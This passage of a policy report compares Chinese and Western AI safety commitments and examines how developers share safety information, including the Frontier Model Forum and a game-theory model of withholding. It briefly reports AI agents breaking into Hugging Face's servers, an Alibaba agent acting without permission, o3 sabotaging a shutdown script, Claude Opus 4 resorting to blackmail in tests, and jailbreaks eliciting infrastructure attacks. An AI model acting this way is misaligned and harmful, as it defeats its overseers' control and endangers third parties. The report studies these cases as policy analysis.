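| Open-source safeguards | none specific to open release | "appropriate" measures |
| Data security | protection of unreleased model weights | protection against data poisoning; encryption and access controls |
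| Incident response | a plan for models that reach a threshold | emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and later improvements, for infrastructure |
| Disclosure | a public safety framework; more detail for "trusted actors" | governance measures, capabilities, limitations and risks |

The largest difference from the Seoul text is that the Chinese commitments include no promise to stop. A company could find that its new model falls short of its own baseline, try and fail to fix it, and release it anyway without clearly breaking any of the six commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would still be accountable for this under the Seoul text, but DeepSeek and Alibaba would not.

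The Chinese text is better in other places. It addresses open-source releases, which is how most leading Chinese developers distribute their models, although the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to them. It also has a real clause on incident response, which the Seoul text lacks. If a swarm of agents broke into a signatory's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the signatory should already have a plan and somebody in charge of it. It is less clear that the clause would apply to the company whose agents broke in, since its own infrastructure might be working normally.

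### The clauses on information

Only Commitment IV requires companies to "report" anything. Companies "identify and report security vulnerabilities in the infrastructure" when they test it, but the text doesn't specify to whom. It probably means the company's own management, since the sentence is about testing its own systems, but it could also mean the authorities. The clause covers vulnerabilities in server software, for example, but not jailbreaks. The incident-response clause doesn't require companies to notify anyone outside the company.

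Under Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their safety and security governance measures and improve transparency "for all stakeholders". A US competitor might count as a stakeholder, but disclosing governance measures would show it that a company has a red team without revealing what the team found. Companies also promise to describe their models' capabilities and limitations, and to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. Service agreements are poorly suited to urgent warnings because customers generally don't read them and companies generally use them to disclaim risks.

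Commitment VI offers the best way for safety information to reach developers abroad. Once a company publishes its research, an engineer at OpenAI can read it as easily as anyone in China. Publishing suits fixes and general findings about how agents misbehave, but not a jailbreak that still works.

If DeepSeek, rather than Zhipu, had found the wording that makes several companies' models write attacks on a water-treatment plant, it would have found the flaw in its own model by doing what Commitment II requires. It should then have a process for reducing the risk, and should probably mention the risk in its documentation. It could write a paper, but it would not have to tell OpenAI, Zhipu or Alibaba. The December text has no equivalent of the Seoul signatories' agreement, however vague, "to work toward information sharing".

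CAICT could still pass warnings between Chinese companies, because it already collects information from signatories and tests their models. Its publications would be less useful to foreigners. In 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results, so an American company that builds on Qwen may not be able to tell whether its model is one of the two high-risk ones.

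### The 2025 Framework

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They present it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, and representatives of several other institutions launched CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), an extended version of the December commitments.

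The first five commitments kept their substance. Commitment VI now includes a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" and to prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI points out that the Framework defines neither term and drops the references to agents and embodied AI. The Framework also drops the mention of "uncontrollable elements", the only part of the December text that touched on AI systems escaping human control. This change came a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

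CAICT's priorities may explain the change. At the launch, Yu warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "high-risk scenarios" presumably refers to such misuse. In a report that November, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely soon. The report did not, however, discuss the weapons Yu had warned about.

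Commitment VII is entirely new. In it, companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to help exchange "experiences and best practices" in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The rest covers public education, skills training and narrowing the gap between people with and without access to AI.

A best practice is a method, such as a good way to test whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent. The commitment doesn't mention the results of running that test on a particular model. It also doesn't mention incidents, vulnerabilities or people who misuse models. A company could keep this promise by sending somebody to give a talk at an event such as CnAISDA's closed-door evening on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) describes that evening, which covered evaluation, standards and cooperation.

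The companies' commitments are weaker on information sharing than the Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the same conference. According to Concordia AI, the plan called for a global framework for "threat information sharing", a phrase that does not appear in the commitments.

Still, exchanging methods has some value. It resembles the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected between the two governments. If American officials or companies want to discuss testing with DeepSeek or Alibaba, the Chinese side can cite Commitment VII as a basis for doing so.

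CAICT published the Framework in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ slightly. In the preamble, self-discipline earns the trust of "the international community" in the English version and of society in the Chinese. Commitment I refers to "realistic" baselines in English, but the Chinese is closer to baselines that fit actual needs, which sound even less like red lines. The Chinese version of Commitment VII is a little firmer, because companies "share" experience and best practices rather than "contribute to the exchange of" them.

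### Whether DeepSeek stayed away

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. If DeepSeek had read the new clause on international exchange and refused to sign, that would be important evidence about the chances of cooperation.

A reader commenting on the article called it highly misleading. The reader said the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which was why no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

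DeepSeek's absence from the Framework probably means very little. CAICT's notice presents the Framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists include no AI company. The notice doesn't list the companies that signed the new version. It says only that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing. Concordia AI also found that CAICT's new website added five companies to the original 17, with no sign that DeepSeek had dropped out, and that the site's examples of good practice concerned six commitments, not seven. The Framework is still more than a work plan, since it is a full set of promises with its own preamble.

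If DeepSeek was absent because companies had not signed the new version, it is doubtful that any company has promised to do what Commitment VII describes. Concordia AI writes as if the signatories had taken on the new commitment, and they may well accept it. But without a list of companies that signed the seven-commitment text, it is safer to treat Commitment VII as a statement by the institutions that launched it, which expect the companies to accept it.

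### How seriously to take the commitments

Singer originally read the Chinese and Seoul texts as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging. Both include red-teaming, transparency and dedicated safety organisations, sometimes in identical words, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He compares this with 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration. He is probably right about where the wording came from, but the texts are most alike on the promises that are easiest for a large technology company to keep, such as setting up a safety team. A promise to stop is harder because it could mean giving up a product.

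Nine months later, Singer and two co-authors asked whether China was serious. They still thought that the texts closely mirrored each other, but they now focused more on what the institutions did. They found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken little substantive action. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly suspected that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, while economic growth remained the government's immediate priority. These doubts are compatible with Singer's earlier view, because companies can adopt similar commitments without taking them very seriously.

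Graylin attended the Shanghai conference in July and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving less computing power for testing. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument, though it could also be true.

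A compliance mentality hinders research that no official has asked for, but it may help a pledge administered by CAICT, a ministry's think tank, because companies that do what the government wants will at least respond to CAICT. The pledge's effect then depends on the government's priorities. Graylin found that regulators were concerned mainly with controlling information, and he expected proposals about loss of control to fare worse than joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Those priorities may already be changing, as Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks.

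The seven commitments do not require a company to tell anyone if it discovers a dangerous flaw in an American model. For the exchange of safety information, this omission is a bigger problem than any lack of sincerity.

### New pledges in 2026

Neither CAICT nor the alliance appears to have revised the commitments in 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter from May to the end of October mention no new version. Chinese industry has instead written separate pledges about agents. In July, the China Internet Association released a pledge on how agents handle personal information, and Baidu and other internet companies signed it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

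On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader commitment, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures, which include better defences against vulnerabilities and malicious exploits, but also faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce. The founding companies agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their work.

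The convention also provides for shared infrastructure that lets different companies' agents connect. This could do more to get companies to exchange warnings than the earlier pledges have. If Alibaba's agents regularly place orders with Tencent's, a flaw in one company's agents also affects the other company, and each has a commercial reason to report it quickly. However, the eight measures don't require companies to report flaws, and the founders that ChinaTechNews names are all Chinese.

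## What the Chinese signatories have done since signing

Zhipu missed the Seoul Commitments' February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework and still had not published one by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, which left them little time to write a framework. Nearly two years later, neither appears to have published one, though the evidence on them is thinner because the index doesn't cover them.

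### The missing safety frameworks

The index covers seven of the 20 Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Zhipu and the French developer Mistral have not. Chinese companies are therefore not the only ones to have missed the deadline. The xAI framework that the institute cites is also dated August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

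It is much harder to find out whether a company follows its framework, because most of the evidence comes from the company. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey answer. In 2026 xAI didn't return the survey, and the institute listed its implementation as "in progress", although xAI's practices probably hadn't changed.

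Zhipu can't easily use a lack of expertise in China as an excuse. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers of general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI, it sets red lines and early-warning indicators for several risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception and self-replication by models. In a companion report, researchers tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. Zhipu could have adapted the framework and published the result within weeks.

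A framework from Zhipu would show American developers which dangerous abilities it tests for and how much danger it would accept before holding back a model. Chinese companies already have this kind of information about American ones. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance from the think tank CAICT, offers OpenAI's framework to Chinese industry as an example of how to set limits on risk. American analysts have no framework from Zhipu to use in the same way.

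### The July 2025 disclosures

In early 2025, CAICT asked signatories of the December 2024 Commitments for details and encouraged them to describe how they evaluate risks, according to Concordia AI. The results appeared on a public website in July 2025. By CAICT's count, 18 of the 22 signatories took part, and the site lists 43 practices under the six commitments, covering areas such as safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. CAICT's report doesn't identify the 18 companies, but DeepSeek was reportedly among them.

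In a notice carried by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), CAICT said that foreign experts at the Shanghai conference had highly praised the companies' work on the commitments. But Concordia AI found brief, mostly generic summaries of common practices, with little detail about any single company. An American developer could learn from the site that Chinese companies attack their own models before release, but not which attacks worked.

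Nobody seems to have checked the disclosures. CAICT promised tests, but six months later it still described them as something industry could do in future to verify the disclosures. It has some of the means to test companies' claims, since it runs a safety benchmark with more than 30 other organisations that includes over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. But a benchmark can only test what a model does, so somebody would have to watch a drill at Baidu to find out whether its emergency plan works.

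The same report contains a few more specific examples, though it doesn't link them to the 43 practices. The speech-technology company iFlytek audits its code and tries to break into its own training platform, looking for flaws such as calls that its servers accept without authorisation. Tencent has built a tool called AI Infra Guard, which recognises 30 kinds of AI software component and looks for vulnerabilities in them. A security engineer at an American company might get an idea or two from these examples, but they concern ordinary computer security and give little information about the models.

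CAICT wrote in January 2026 that data on vulnerabilities, lessons from past cases and technical defences were scattered among Chinese companies, with no common platform for exchanging them. Most companies that ran into a problem therefore struggled to learn how others had dealt with it. CAICT said it was building a database of AI vulnerabilities to which security companies and independent hackers could contribute. At the start of 2026, there was not yet a finished Chinese scheme for sharing warnings that an American developer could join.

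### The grades

The most detailed outside assessment is the index the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The institute gathered public evidence on nine developers, sent each a survey, and sorted the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's score is the average of its domain grades, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table gives the results for the three Chinese companies and, for comparison, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

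| | Signed in Seoul | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| Zhipu | yes | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba | no | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | yes | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | no | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | yes | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments and Alibaba didn't, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Two Western signatories scored lower than both. Signing seems to predict very little about a company's conduct. If anything, the comparison favors Zhipu, because companies without a framework got some credit for having signed relevant commitments. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's grades have both fallen from the D they received in the previous edition, in winter 2025.

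An F in risk assessment mostly means that the reviewers found little to assess. The institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company does poor safety work or does decent work and doesn't publish it. The grades are also based on Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V3.2, and both companies have released newer models since.

One indicator, serious incident reporting, is directly relevant to the exchange of safety information. The institute looked for promises to report serious incidents or dangerous capabilities to governments, other companies or the public, and for reports that companies had published. It counted near misses and scheming by models as incidents. Reviewers didn't grade the indicator separately, but the companies' entries differ sharply. OpenAI's entry lists a series of reports, from February 2024 to February 2026, that describe the tactics of groups that misused its models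 and the number of accounts OpenAI closed. Anthropic's entry includes its November 2025 account of a cyber-espionage campaign that attackers ran largely with AI.

For Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute lists only what Chinese law requires them to tell the authorities, and no public incident reports. DeepSeek's security team can read how OpenAI caught a phishing gang and look for the same signs in its own accounts, but OpenAI has no similar report from DeepSeek to use. The institute also found no incident reports from xAI or Mistral, so the gap is not only between Chinese and Western companies.

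Zhipu returned the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index survey in July 2025, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, according to the institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). It also returned the 2026 survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek ignored.

In late 2025, Zhipu described quite serious emergency preparations to the Future of Life Institute. It said it could return all its users to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, and had tested this in the past year. It said it could also restrict particular functions, such as web browsing, worldwide. It reported having held at least one live drill and having a written plan, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

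The institute doesn't verify such answers. Even if they are all true, a rollback doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. An American company that had built a product on GLM weights would need a warning from Zhipu, but Zhipu's answers mention emergency contacts only at government agencies.

### What Chinese developers have disclosed about their models

Moonshot, which has signed neither the Seoul nor the December 2024 Commitments, made perhaps the most useful disclosure of 2026. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

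Without the filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. With it, the gain was 48 points, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. It probably didn't remove more because hacking and programming require many of the same skills, which Moonshot could hardly take out without ruining the product. Moonshot could have published only the lower score and called the model safer. Publishing both is useful to any developer considering the same method, because the comparison suggests that filtering helps but leaves a model very good at hacking.

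American developers can also investigate further themselves. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, so an engineer at Anthropic could retrain a copy on a small set of hacking examples and measure how quickly the missing skill returns. If it returns in an afternoon, the filtering offers little protection against a determined attacker. It would help even more if Moonshot published its filtering rules, but attackers could then use them to see which data to put back.

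The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that one of Alibaba's AI agents had acted without permission, and they thought the company had dealt with the problem properly. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. This is the Chinese case most similar in kind to the Hugging Face hack, though nothing suggests that it was nearly as serious. OpenAI would most like to know what the agent in such a case was trying to do, how it got around its restrictions and how it was detected, since OpenAI's own agents might do the same.

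Zhipu has disclosed a dangerous capability, but it did so to promote its model. American developers learned from its August announcement of GLM-5.3's cybersecurity score that a very strong hacking model was available to download. Anthropic, not Zhipu, later warned that the model's safeguards were weak.

Chinese researchers have also found and published at least one flaw in an American developer's models. A team from Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Ant Group, one of the original 17 signatories, studied the vocabularies of language models, the fixed lists of word fragments that models use to process and generate text. An unsuitable phrase gets its own entry if it was common enough in the training text, so the list is evidence of what that text contained. CAICT reports that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT series was polluted in this way,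 and that the problem persisted in GPT-5.

OpenAI could learn from this that it needed to clean its Chinese training data, and the team's automated method for spotting bad entries would help. Ant Group took part without any promise requiring it to, and the companies didn't need an agreement. But the finding was easy to publish because, unlike a working jailbreak, it is of little use to an attacker.

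Research papers are the most regular source of safety information. Concordia AI counted about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from about seven a month in 2023. Most of the research groups were at universities, but the number of company laboratories publishing regularly in the field rose from two to five between May and December 2024. In January 2025, according to Concordia AI, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy showed that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model learn to supervise them. This could be directly useful to Anthropic or OpenAI, which will also have to use weaker supervisors to oversee stronger models. However, the paper describes a general method and does not report what Alibaba's Qwen models can do.

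Reports of worrying behaviour in named models still come mainly from tests of American ones. To show Chinese readers that advanced models can resist control, CAICT cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 evaded or sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario. Chinese developers have published less about how their models behave, but there is little reason to think those models behave better.

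### What foreign assessments may miss

A foreign index can miss much of a Chinese developer's safety work, because the developer reports some of it to regulators and publishes some only in Chinese. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 public chatbots and image generators under China's filing system. According to Concordia AI, a developer must give the internet regulator access to a model before release, and both provincial and national officials must approve it. So officials in Beijing have examined DeepSeek's models in ways that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not. The institute itself suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their regulators instead.

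In July 2026, China's internet regulator described the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI in a notice reproduced by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The regulator said officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, and it listed measures taken by individual companies. Zhipu had built a model to review content in several media. MiniMax was detecting and blocking people who used its AI to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added checks for anomalies to the collection and preparation of its training data, and Alibaba had improved its keyword filters. The notice came out a month after the index's cut-off date, and someone reading only English model reports would miss this kind of evidence.

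The language barrier probably explains only a small part of the low grades. The institute gave its seven reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, and one of them, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Even Concordia AI, which reads the Chinese sources, left companies' internal safety practices out of its review of 2024 because the companies disclosed so little about them.

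The companies' disclosures to regulators are a stronger point in their favour, but they mostly concern other risks. The filing system tests for discrimination, commercial violations and content that contradicts "core socialist values". According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed the risks of frontier models as of mid-2026. The regulator's file on GLM-5 therefore probably contains much more about what the model says on politics than about whether it can help somebody build a weapon. Most of the measures in the July notice concern the same kinds of risk as the filing tests, and the clearest exception is MiniMax's blocking of virus writers.

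If Zhipu's and DeepSeek's safety work has been undercounted, they deserve somewhat better marks for safety. American developers would still learn little from that work, because they have no access to filings with Chinese regulators. OpenAI would like to know how MiniMax recognises people who write viruses, since the same people may well have accounts with OpenAI. The notice mentions only that MiniMax blocks them. To learn more, OpenAI would have to ask MiniMax or wait for the Chinese government to tell the US government.

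## How American developers share safety information, and why Chinese firms are outside

If Anthropic blocked virus writers, OpenAI would have a much better chance of learning how to recognise them than if a Chinese company did. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit they founded with Google and Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share safety and security information with each other. No Chinese company is part of this agreement, which is probably the best working example of information sharing between AI developers.

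Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum is a trade body with a safety mandate, and its members compete for the same customers.

### What the agreement covers

The Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing from the start, but the legal work was slow. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they would need. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds something dangerous may still keep it to itself. Anything a member does share must fall into one of three categories:

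- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model that somebody could exploit, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might share the name of a hacking group, its methods or the technical traces it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

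Some cases fit these categories badly. A gang that writes ransomware through ordinary paid accounts has permission to use the model until the company bans it, so it may not count as a threat. The Forum doesn't seem to apply this distinction strictly, since it briefed members on OpenAI's reports about such groups even before the agreement. The agreement also has no category for incidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company could have told other members what the agents did unaided, as a capability of concern, but the agreement doesn't ask for an account of the whole event.

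### How a warning travels

Suppose OpenAI's testers, rather than Zhipu's, had found the wording that makes several companies' models write attacks on a water-treatment plant. A jailbreak is clearly a vulnerability, so OpenAI may share it. If it does, it sends the wording in confidence to the Forum's other members, using legal and technical arrangements the Forum built to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

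The recipients may then use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine, all tied to safety and security. Anthropic could add the wording to its tests, train Claude to refuse it, or search its logs for accounts that had already tried it. It presumably could not show the jailbreak to OpenAI's customers as a reason to switch to Claude. This restriction makes a company's lawyers much more willing to approve a disclosure, because the recipient can't use it in a sales pitch.

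Anthropic would also need to know how urgent the problem is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for rating jailbreaks that concern cyberattacks. The method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily somebody could discover it. A single sentence that anyone can paste into a chatbot would presumably rate higher than a trick that takes an expert six hours. The Forum is accepting public comments on the method until 21 December 2026, so an engineer at Zhipu can read it and suggest changes, but would not receive the jailbreaks that members rate with it.

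The Forum has not mentioned any deadline for passing on a warning, or any penalty for keeping one back.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that in the first year members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could come from a biologist doing legitimate work or from a terrorist. This work produced sets of test questions and guidance on how models should respond. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

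These statements are encouraging, but they come from a body whose board consists of the companies concerned. The Forum didn't say how many jailbreaks its members have shared, and it gave no example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. It also didn't say whether all six members contribute or two supply most of the information. It has good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but publishing the number of warnings, or the typical time between discovery and disclosure, would hardly help an attacker. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share their most alarming findings or mostly those they were going to publish anyway.

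### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief also distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continuously exchange findings before anything has gone wrong. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a public authority of a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the event and repairing the damage.

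In the Hugging Face case, stopping the agents was incident response, and formally notifying an American agency would have been incident reporting. Telling Anthropic how the agents broke in, so that it could check whether its own agents might do the same, would have been information sharing.

The Forum wants to keep sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators because companies share less when they expect to be punished for it. If telling other members about a near miss automatically obliged OpenAI to report it to a regulator, its lawyers would probably advise it to share fewer near misses. The Forum therefore suggests that companies share less serious events and early warnings voluntarily, and report only events above a clear threshold. This is sensible, but it also benefits the members, because regulators and the public don't learn about near misses that stay inside the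 Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only information sharing. Its slides for a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe the Forum as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The channel that Bessent proposed to Beijing is closer to incident reporting, except that both sender and recipient would be governments.

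### Tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

Some exchanges take place outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, looking for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed. They published the results on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Each company found flaws in the other's models. Because the results are public, DeepSeek could learn about as much from them as Google could.

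Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety findings about each other despite a dispute over OpenAI's use of Claude. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had already restricted OpenAI's access to the model for violating its terms of service.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly went further in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that the companies had discussed a testing agreement earlier that year. A Chinese summary of the report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Excluding unreleased models would have limited the value of the tests quite severely, because a warning is most useful before anyone can misuse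 the model.

The companies abandoned the deal after reaching the contract stage, for reasons nobody has made public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), written for investors, suggests a few possible explanations. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could train its own model on the answers. A warning also creates legal risk for the company that receives it. If Anthropic tells OpenAI in writing that an OpenAI model is dangerous and OpenAI releases it anyway, anyone harmed can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed similar tests between companies, thinks the liability would be "enormous". None of this is evidence about why the deal failed, but the point about liability is a good one, because it means a company may prefer not to be told.

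The companies have continued to talk in some form. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Why rivals withhold

Economists have studied this problem in computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that spend money on protecting their computers and can tell each other what they learn. Sharing lets each company reach the same level of security at lower cost. Each then spends less, so overall security may rise or fall, depending on how much the shared information is worth. But each company does best by using what the others send and sending nothing back. Unless something rewards sharing or punishes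 withholding, companies will try to do this, and all of them end up with too little security.

The following example illustrates this with invented numbers. Companies A and B each discover one jailbreak per quarter that also works on the other's model. Learning about the other's jailbreak is worth $10 million, because the recipient can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Sharing a jailbreak costs the sender $4 million in staff time, legal risk and lost competitive advantage. The table shows each company's quarterly gain or loss in millions of dollars.

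| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A +6, B +6 | A −4, B +10 |
| A withholds | A +10, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

If B shares, A gets 10 by withholding and 6 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 4 by sharing. So A is better off by 4 if it withholds, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get 0, when they could have had 6 each by sharing.

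The result can change if the companies expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose that B will stop sharing for good if it notices A withholding. Call the benefit of receiving a jailbreak b, the cost of sending one c, the chance that the partnership lasts another quarter d, and the chance that B notices p. By withholding once, A saves c now but risks losing b − c in every later quarter. Sharing is worthwhile for A if

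c ≤ p × d(b − c)/(1 − d).

If B always notices when A withholds information (p = 1), A should share as long as the partnership has at least a 40% chance of lasting each further quarter. But B will often not notice, because a company that sends nothing may have found nothing. If B has only a 10% chance of noticing, A should share only if the partnership has at least an 87% chance of lasting each further quarter.

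This helps explain the Forum's purpose. Its meetings and its requirement that members fund it for at least three years make the partnership more likely to last, and regular contact between technical teams makes it easier to notice when a member withholds information. Its confidentiality rules and limits on how information can be used reduce what a developer loses by sharing it. If they cut that loss, c, from 4 to 1, the 87% falls to 53%, even if B still notices withholding only one time in ten.

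Sharing can also pay off immediately if A suffers when B's model causes harm. Suppose an attack using B's model would damage the whole industry's reputation, and warning B saves A an expected $5 million. After the cost of sharing, A gains $1 million even if B never sends anything back. Companies should therefore be most willing to warn each other about disasters that the public would blame on AI in general.

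The 2003 model leaves out the harm that AI misuse does to people outside the company. A company that fails to protect its own computers bears much of the damage itself, but if somebody uses a chatbot to attack a waterworks, the people who drink the water bear most of it. The $10 million in the example includes only the developer's own losses. So even companies that cooperated perfectly in their own interest would share less information than the public should want.

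### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, though the number of exchanges varied widely between them.

| | Exchanges | What the company wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
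|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, harmless rewrites of politically sensitive questions | request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, agents, use of computers, vision | request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools | request and infrastructure data, with timing that matched its product plans |

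Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. The resellers run large networks of accounts and mix the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The requests were designed to produce training material. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, so that another model could learn to imitate that reasoning. DeepSeek also used Claude to score answers while training its own model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's operation while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

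Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published on the same day as Anthropic's accusation, distinguishes this authorised use from covert copying that often breaks the developer's terms. It treats covert copying as a safety problem because the copy may gain the original's skills without its safeguards. This is plausible, because a model trained on millions of Claude's answers about programming and none of its refusals would learn to program but have no examples of refusing. But the company can add its own safeguards afterwards, and Moonshot's filtering of cyberattack material in October shows that at least one of the accused companies makes some effort to do this.

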